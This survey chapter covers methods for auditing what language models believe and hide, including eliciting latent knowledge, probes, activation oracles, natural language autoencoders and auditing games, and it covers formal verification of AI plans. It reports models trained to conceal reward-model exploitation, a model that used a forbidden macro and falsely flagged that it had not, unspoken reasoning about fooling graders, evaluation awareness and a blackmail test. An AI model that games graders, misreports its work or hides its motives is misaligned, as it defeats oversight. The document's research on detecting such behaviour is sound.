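In all of these experiments, people knew the right answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what happens when they don't. Their argument concerns a system that guards a diamond, and it can be set out in steps:

1. Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show after a sequence of actions, then choose actions whose predicted video looks good.
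2. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. A good predictor represents the tampering, because it affects the video.
3. The developers train a second model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. People supply the training answers for situations they understand.
4. One possible reporter translates what the predictor represents into an answer. Another works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and says that.
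5. Whenever the labels are right, the two reporters give the same answer, so they do equally well in training.
6. They disagree when the cameras mislead people. Nobody can supply the correct label there, so the labels never favour the honest reporter.

The second reporter is called the *human simulator*. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the predictor and the person as each having a Bayes net, a diagram of how variables depend on one another. An honest reporter maps the hidden variables in the predictor's net onto those in the person's. The human simulator translates only the observations and infers everything else as the person would.

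Friedl and colleagues' impossibility proof applies to training that evaluates a system only by its behaviour. Here the reporter has full access to the predictor's activations, but the difficulty remains because people supply the labels.

One reply is to prefer the simpler reporter, in the hope that reading off an answer takes less work than simulating a person. This may hold when the predictor uses roughly human concepts. A predictor that represents the world as, say, interactions between atoms would be much harder to translate, so simulating a person could be easier.

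Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. This should penalize the human simulator, which ignores much of that state. But the simulator can make its answers vary more, without being any more honest, by using the state as a source of random numbers. For example, if a person watching the video would think there was a 5% chance of tampering, the simulator can report tampering in a random 5% of cases.

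Requiring the answers to be consistent does not help much either, since a sensible person's conclusions from a misleading video are also consistent. A more practical suggestion is to train on cases where an ordinary observer would be fooled but the developers know the truth, for example from a hidden second camera. This resembles von Klinski and colleagues' method of separating truth from obedience, which worked well. Such training rules out a reporter that simulates an observer with one camera, but not one that simulates an observer with two, which would fail whenever both cameras were wrong.

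The argument shows only that the labels permit a dishonest reporter. Training might not produce one. The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, deliberately looks for methods that work in the worst case. A linear truth probe is also too simple to simulate a person's reasoning about a video, but it wouldn't have to if the model had already done so. A model trained on human text probably represents what people tend to believe, since this helps it predict what they write, and a probe could pick up that representation instead of the model's own belief. The role-play experiments show that a probe can pick up the model's own belief when people know the facts, but no comparable test is possible for facts that nobody can check.

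### A log of beliefs

A truth probe tests one statement at a time, and someone has to choose the statement. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, calling for methods that describe a system in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or assigning it a probability. His central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a system that continuously lists what an AI system believes and aims at, and how strongly. In his chess example, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a particular queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

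A list of active concepts is not enough to identify a belief. As Chalmers points out, "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full proposition does not show whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many recognisable features, mostly supply concepts, but unlike probes they do not need a list of questions in advance. A 2024 method that Chalmers discusses partly combines the advantages of both. It uses one probe to find names in a text, another to find countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. This produces statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every pair.

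A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing is committed to endlessly many others, such as that either the first thing is true or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. He responds to the objection that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs, by saying that the project needs only a looser notion of attitudes, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

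The strength of a system's beliefs may be the hardest part of the log to obtain. A truth probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but it is trained only on statements that are plainly true or plainly false. If it outputs 0.7 for a new statement, the activations lie somewhere between those two groups. The model may be 70% sure, or its truth direction may be slightly different for that topic. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition offers a partial check, since the numbers for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. But a probe that gave 0.7 and 0.3 would pass even if the model's actual degree of belief in the statement was 0.9.

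## Auditing with self-reports, trained decoders and planted knowledge

Truth probes test specific statements, but an auditor often doesn't know which statement to test, because the model may have a goal or a secret that nobody suspects. Auditors can instead ask the model about itself, or train a second model to describe the first one's activations. Both methods produce fluent text that may be false.

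### Asking a model about its own activations

Models can imitate the human writing about inner life that they learn from, so a convincing self-report proves little. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested self-reports by putting a known concept into a model's activations. To get a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

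Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That influence must be internal, which excludes cases where a model infers what it is thinking about by rereading its own output, such as its repeated mentions of the sea. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it has the thought, and not merely be inclined to say the word.

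Injection tests the first two criteria directly. For the third, a language model graded the replies and accepted only those that reported an injection before naming the concept. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth, which is that a bias toward saying "dust" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts.

With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The vectors did not push the model towards "yes" on unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain its successes. In many of the failures, the model denied detecting anything. In one of these, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model said it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm.

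At these rates, if half of all trials contained an injection, a trial without a correct report would still have a 44% chance of containing one. The prompt's explanation of what to look for also helped. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 replies from trials with an injection suggested any awareness of the concept.

In another experiment, he forced the model to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and in the examples shown it made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect, so the model's answer about whether it had meant the word drew on its earlier activations.

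### Predicting its own behaviour

Researchers can check some self-reports without looking inside the model. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ask models questions such as whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer. They check the models' replies by sampling several responses to each version of the prompt. In one case, they added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. The answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet both models predicted no change.

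A model whose answers change on only 5% of edits would score 95% at predicting those changes if it always predicted no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract from the model's score the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual example. On this measure, current models have some skill but are far from perfect, and stronger models are not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, gave a 92% chance that its code for one problem would call at least one function from a list of built-ins, but only one of five samples did.

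Reinforcement learning on automatically generated questions of this kind improved the overall skill of three families of open models, and some of the improvement transferred to tasks outside the training data. But the gains did not consistently look like introspection. A model can improve by learning how language models in general respond to edits, which an outside observer could also learn. Such training may give an auditor better predictions of behaviour, but it offers little reason to trust the model about things nobody can observe, such as its goals.

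### Training a decoder

A model that wanted to hide something could simply lie in a self-report. A separate decoder avoids this problem by answering from the activations. Researchers call the task LatentQA, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose decoders for it. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under investigation (the target) with a small set of extra trained weights. It works as follows:

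1. Run the target on a prompt and record its activations at one layer.
2. Give the oracle a question in ordinary language, preceded by one placeholder token for each recorded activation.
3. Early in the oracle's own processing, add each recorded vector $v$ to the oracle's activation $h$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

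4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The training data had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest had the oracle predict the words before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, a kind of model absent from the oracles' training data. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about one word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no activations, which is to start a message with words like "The secret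 is" and let the model finish it.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the context

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so a decoder, which is itself a language model, could reconstruct that text and answer from it. This shortcut is called *text inversion*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether earlier decoders needed the activations at all. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, a trained Llama decoder averaged 64%, and the same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the text. A Ministral model averaged 61% as a decoder and 68% when given only the text.

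They next fine-tuned a target on biographies of invented people that were not in the decoder's training data. The decoder scored zero on all six attributes. Then they reversed the arrangement, so that the decoder was trained on invented people and the target was not. The decoder now gave the correct answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful decoder would not have answered at all, because the target did not contain the information.

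Secret words make a better test because the text does not contain them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a particularly well-controlled version, in which three models with different secrets process identical text. The decoder's descriptions differ between the three models, which text inversion cannot explain. Decoders can also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

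### When to believe the decoder

Oracles answer even when they have little to go on. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell their good answers from their bad ones, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each of four oracles. The oracle either wrote its answer freely or chose from a list of the 20 possible words, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. The last three columns give the AUROC of three confidence measures, where 0.5 is chance:

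| Target model | Right, free answer | Right, choosing from list | AUROC, number the oracle states | AUROC, agreement of 20 free answers | AUROC, probability of chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The stated numbers are useless, and for one oracle they were higher on average when it was wrong. The list helps so much because it excludes generic words such as "secret" or "password", which make up most of the wrong free answers. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list, so the next best option is to ask repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on secret words from 47% to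 94% by keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which left answers to 19% of the questions. Agreement can also mislead in a way that secret words don't reveal, because a decoder that always falls back on the same stereotype will give the same answer every time.

Bauer and colleagues also found that some reports of oracles failing were too pessimistic. On a test for flattery, an oracle that nearly always answered "No" was right 50% of the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Their changes to training made oracles less vague and less likely to make things up, though the researchers say oracles still make things up often.

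### Descriptions without a question

A question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may produce a plausible yes. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, need no question. One copy of the target, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training both reduces the average error

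$$\lVert h - \mathrm{reconstructor}(\mathrm{verbaliser}(h)) \rVert^2$$

After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, but the training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The developers keep it readable by first training both parts on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. They also checked for a hidden code in the wording, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions.

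The descriptions still contain many false details. One wrongly attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and that claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, whereas auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning.

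*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more basic doubt with an autoencoder that started from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The part that writes descriptions and the part that reconstructs activations from them had presumably settled on a consistent but false vocabulary. Paraphrasing the descriptions, even into French, would not expose this, because the word for "dogs" could still stand for baking. If this holds for large models, accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true.

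Intervention provides better evidence. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

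*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes tests that resemble auditing tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations held information that the model did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer a lot more from the text alone, which leaves less for a decoder to reveal.

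All of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, some scores fell while the reconstructions kept improving. The score on another test, of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, barely changed with further training or a better design. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

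### Planting something for auditors to find

Nobody knows what an ordinary model is hiding, if anything, so researchers test audits with an *auditing game*. One team trains a model to hide something, and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2025. They planted a false belief in a model by training it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models that score AI systems during training share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, the auditor must discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

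Earlier tools had succeeded at this auditing game by helping auditors trace the behaviour to the training documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with this hidden motive, but no access to its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. When it succeeded, the agent typically got the model to produce one of the odd behaviours, then read the autoencoder's descriptions, which connected that behaviour with known reward model biases. The autoencoder's training text did not include the fictional study, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the study. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them.

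At a 13% success rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the fictional study almost immediately. Those with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in post-training and mostly searched there.

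A test with a single planted secret may favour one tool by chance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The most effective tools for the auditing agent used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts, and did not read activations. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against revealing the behaviour made auditing harder.

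The model also has to learn the planted knowledge well for the audit to be a fair test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people. The models answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, this barely counts as belief. Given only the activations from a prompt containing a person's name, the oracles recovered about 14% of the facts in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. The models' inconsistent knowledge of the facts may partly explain these low rates.

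*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's success in auditing games may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally, because real models acquire their tendencies from a vast mixture of training rather than from one narrow addition.

### Audits of Claude models before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they found such examples in the data.

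In a training task, Mythos Preview used a macro even though the instructions forbade macros, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar unspoken reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

Auditors particularly want to know whether a model suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. If the model declines to blackmail him because it suspects a test, its restraint shows little about what it would do in a real case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 26%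 of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. They flagged less than 1% of responses in ordinary conversations with Claude.

These figures depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens and do not estimate how strongly the model believed anything. In the blackmail test, this method flagged fewer responses than simply reading the model's text did, because the sample often missed the short passage that expressed suspicion. Describing the activation at every token would take too much compute for long transcripts, since each description is about 500 tokens long.

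No one can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a representation of something simpler, such as the format of a benchmark, would have moved the same way. This objection is hard to dismiss because the grading counted a description as awareness even if it only noted a resemblance to SWE-bench.

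An auditor can also ask an activation oracle directly what a model believes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a specially built model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the oracle's scores for the two words. It averages the scores over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for the last one named. The oracle could still be responding to a prompt that looks like a test rather than to the model's belief.

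## What formal verification of a world model requires

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds in every case its assumptions cover. By contrast, an auditor who asks an activation oracle a thousand questions still can't be certain about the next answer. Some researchers want to write an explicit world model outside the AI system and prove that the system's plans are safe according to that model. Others want to prove something about the network itself, starting from an account of how it computes its answers.

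### Checking plans against a written model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) contains the best-known proposal for an external model. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states, in the same terms, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier checks its outputs and blocks any it can't verify.

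Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that a medical system never prescribes more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that the prescriptions are harmless, because that depends on what the drug does in the body.

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
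|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
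| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

The implicit world models of the earlier sections belong at level 1. A network trained on chess transcripts could serve as a chess simulator, but a proof that relied on it would treat as legal every illegal move that an adversary can make it produce. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", a cautious system that infers a probability distribution over theories, would reach level 2. At level 3, a language model might write a simulation as a short program for experts to read and correct. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on facts about the world, such as "this program always returns its list in order". One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

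Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and automated searches for failures, like the one that beat the chess networks, are in the middle. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above, where the verifier can quantify how much it has left uncovered or give a firm bound on the probability of failure. People don't need to follow the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

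### A model that leaves nothing out

A world model can support a proof without being precise, provided it is a *sound abstraction*. Take the simplest case, with no probabilities. Let $a$ be a function that sorts each detailed state $x$ of the real system into one coarse state $a(x)$. The coarse model is sound if, for all states $x$ and $x'$,

$$x \to x' \quad \text{implies} \quad a(x) \to a(x')$$

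where the arrow means "can be followed by". Anything that can happen in reality must be possible in the model. The model may also allow things that never happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model list the behaviours each person might show, without assigning them probabilities, since nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. The verifier would have to establish safety for every listed behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian stands six metres from a lane, and the model allows her to move in any direction at up to three metres per second. She can't reach the lane in under two seconds, so a car that will have passed by then is safe whatever she does. A limit of 13 metres per second would cover even the fastest sprinters, but the car would have less than half a second to pass and would rarely be allowed to. If she can actually run at four metres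 per second, the model with the three-metre limit is unsound, and the proof doesn't guarantee safety.

Soundness means that everything a model represents as true is true, both here and in the earlier chess example. A sound chess model generates only legal moves, but it may omit most of them. Such a model would be unsound as an abstraction for a safety proof, where omitting something means that it cannot happen. The safety proof therefore needs what the earlier section called completeness, but the abstraction must not allow so much that nothing can be proved. This is a problem for models learned from examples, because Gold's theorem and its successors concern the difficulty of finding out what the examples leave out.

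### A small error repeated a thousand times

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the world model may be wrong, and they give a simple calculation of what this costs. If the chance of a model error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps, then the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a proof that covers ten steps supports 99% confidence, and one that covers 100 steps supports 90%. At 1,000 steps,

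$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so a flawless proof of safety supports only about 37% confidence. This is a minimum, since many model errors would do no harm. The formula also takes $\varepsilon$ to be the chance of an error given that the model has been right so far. If the errors could follow any pattern, the thousand chances of 0.1% might add up to certainty, and the minimum would be zero.

Supporting 99% confidence over 1,000 steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000. The proof can't establish this number, because it is about the model, and whether the model matches the world is an empirical question. Establishing one in 100,000 by observation alone would take about 300,000 steps without a model error, by the same reasoning that let 300 right answers rule out error rates above 1%. Conditions would also have to stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary testing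 for this reason, noting that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The same change would undermine a tested world model of traffic.

Engineers can reduce the problem with a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model allows and hands control to a cautious backup system when they disagree. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next two steps. Such short proofs are easier to produce, but repeating them 500 times does not make the model more accurate over 1,000 steps. The benefit comes from catching errors between proofs. If the monitor caught 99% of model errors in time, the effective $\varepsilon$ would fall from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the supported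 confidence would rise from 37% to 99%, though engineers would also need evidence that the monitor catches that many errors.

### Can anyone write the model?

Critics doubt that a usable model and specification can exist for the risks that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

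Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about its starting state. When researchers at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

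Ammann replies that safety doesn't require a prediction of the illness. To prove that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This is a good answer to the demand for complete initial data, since nobody would need to measure a particular body, just as nobody had to measure the pedestrian's thoughts. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, as cautious models usually reject some safe options. However, it still requires a reliable limit on how any two proteins can interact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in the field. The check also wouldn't show that a virus is harmless, since a virus that destroyed crops would pass.

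Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but keeps it honest.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit.

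The second reply is weaker than it seems, because an AI system needs only one plan that works and can correct its course along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a capable enough agent has an accurate model, but that model may be spread across the agent's choices in a form nobody can read. The third reply is right, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the assumptions down.

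Specifications raise a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but point out that this requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. None of the probes and decoders in the previous two sections is reliable enough for a proof. The specification could instead use a simpler proxy for harm, but the proxy may stop tracking harm once a capable system starts optimising for it.

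They answer that other approaches to safety need specifications too, and that many useful ones are easy to write. Building a DNA machine that refuses to make certain listed pathogens is a much more modest goal than building one that refuses to make anything harmful. But their paper also proposes the ambitious version, a system that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set bound, so Dickson is criticizing something they proposed.

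Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She thinks it fits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with well-established science. But she also proposes it for AI systems that may be able to manipulate their users, and a reader of her post asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. One of her proposals avoids the need for such a model by requiring a proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system then can't hide a message in its choice of solution, because it can only give the answer or decline. The reader asks how much economically valuable work has a provably unique answer, and the post gives no figure. Another commenter denies that informative sound models are feasible.

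Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but people would then have to trust whoever makes and inspects the hardware.

### How the British programme changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. The original plan was to use frontier AI to run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

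In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected for a year, and would probably gain many of the abilities he wanted to fund even without the funding. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than before, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not select no one.

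By May 2026 Ammann was the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she sets out the revised plan, which moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into open-source tools for building and checking formal models. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Safeguarded AI runs until the end of 2027.

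The change of course moves the work to software, where a world model is easiest to write because, as in chess, people made the rules. It doesn't show that the gatekeeper design fails, since nobody has tried the design on the problems it was meant for. The programme still lists physical systems as later work. For scientific models of things like epidemics and the climate, Ammann writes that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

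Dickson had predicted that AI would not give major help with formal verification until it was superhuman, and therefore too late. He already accepted that AI would help find proofs, and progress in that area has been fast enough for ARIA to drop its own effort. His doubts were about the models and specifications. The new plan also treats these as the weak point, because people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions once machines can search for and check proofs.

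### Proving something about the network

An external model leaves the network unexplained. The alternative is to prove something about the network's own computation, which Dalrymple and colleagues think could be easier or harder depending on the domain. It may be harder for chess, because the rules are much shorter than a program that plays well. A network can also implement simple rules in a complicated way, as the Othello network did with its many special cases.

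Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose a task that is much simpler than Othello. A network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 transformers to do this, each with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. For each network $M$ they wanted a proven lower limit $b$ on its accuracy:

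$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(\max(t), M(t))\big] \ge b$$

Here $t$ is a list of four random numbers, and $f$ is 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the list would multiply the cases by 64.

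A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network's behaviour on a complicated list follows from its behaviour on simpler ones. For example, if the network is right on [10, 10, 40, 30], [25, 25, 40, 30] and a few other lists of this kind, a theorem guarantees that it is right on [10, 25, 40, 30]. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

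Still shorter proofs simplify the network's matrices as well. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the calculation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The proven accuracy falls as the proofs get shorter because a shorter proof uses less information about the network and relies on worst-case assumptions for the rest.

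Worst-case assumptions can make a bound much looser than necessary, and the averaging trick can tighten it. Suppose an answer depends on the sum of two parts. The first part is 0 or 10, depending on some quantity $y$, and the second part cancels the first to within 1, so the sum is never below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately adds 0 and −11 to get a lower bound of −11. But those two worst cases require different values of $y$, so they can't occur together. If the proof first moves the second part's average for each value of $y$ into the first part, the two cancel and the lower bound becomes −1. In the real proofs, this step doubled the proven accuracy.

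A short proof about a network is possible only where someone has noticed that two of its parts are related. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, a product of several matrices determines the attention, and a single pattern accounts for nearly all of that product. Replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately also causes little error in practice, but nobody has a short argument for why the separate errors don't reinforce one another. When Gross and colleagues assumed that the errors did, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof established almost nothing. They expect this to be a major obstacle in larger networks.

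Even the 95.3% proof falls well short of soundness, because it leaves nearly 800,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and an adversary would look for those. The proof does provide a strict test of an explanation, though. Among proofs of the same length, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

### The largest networks so far

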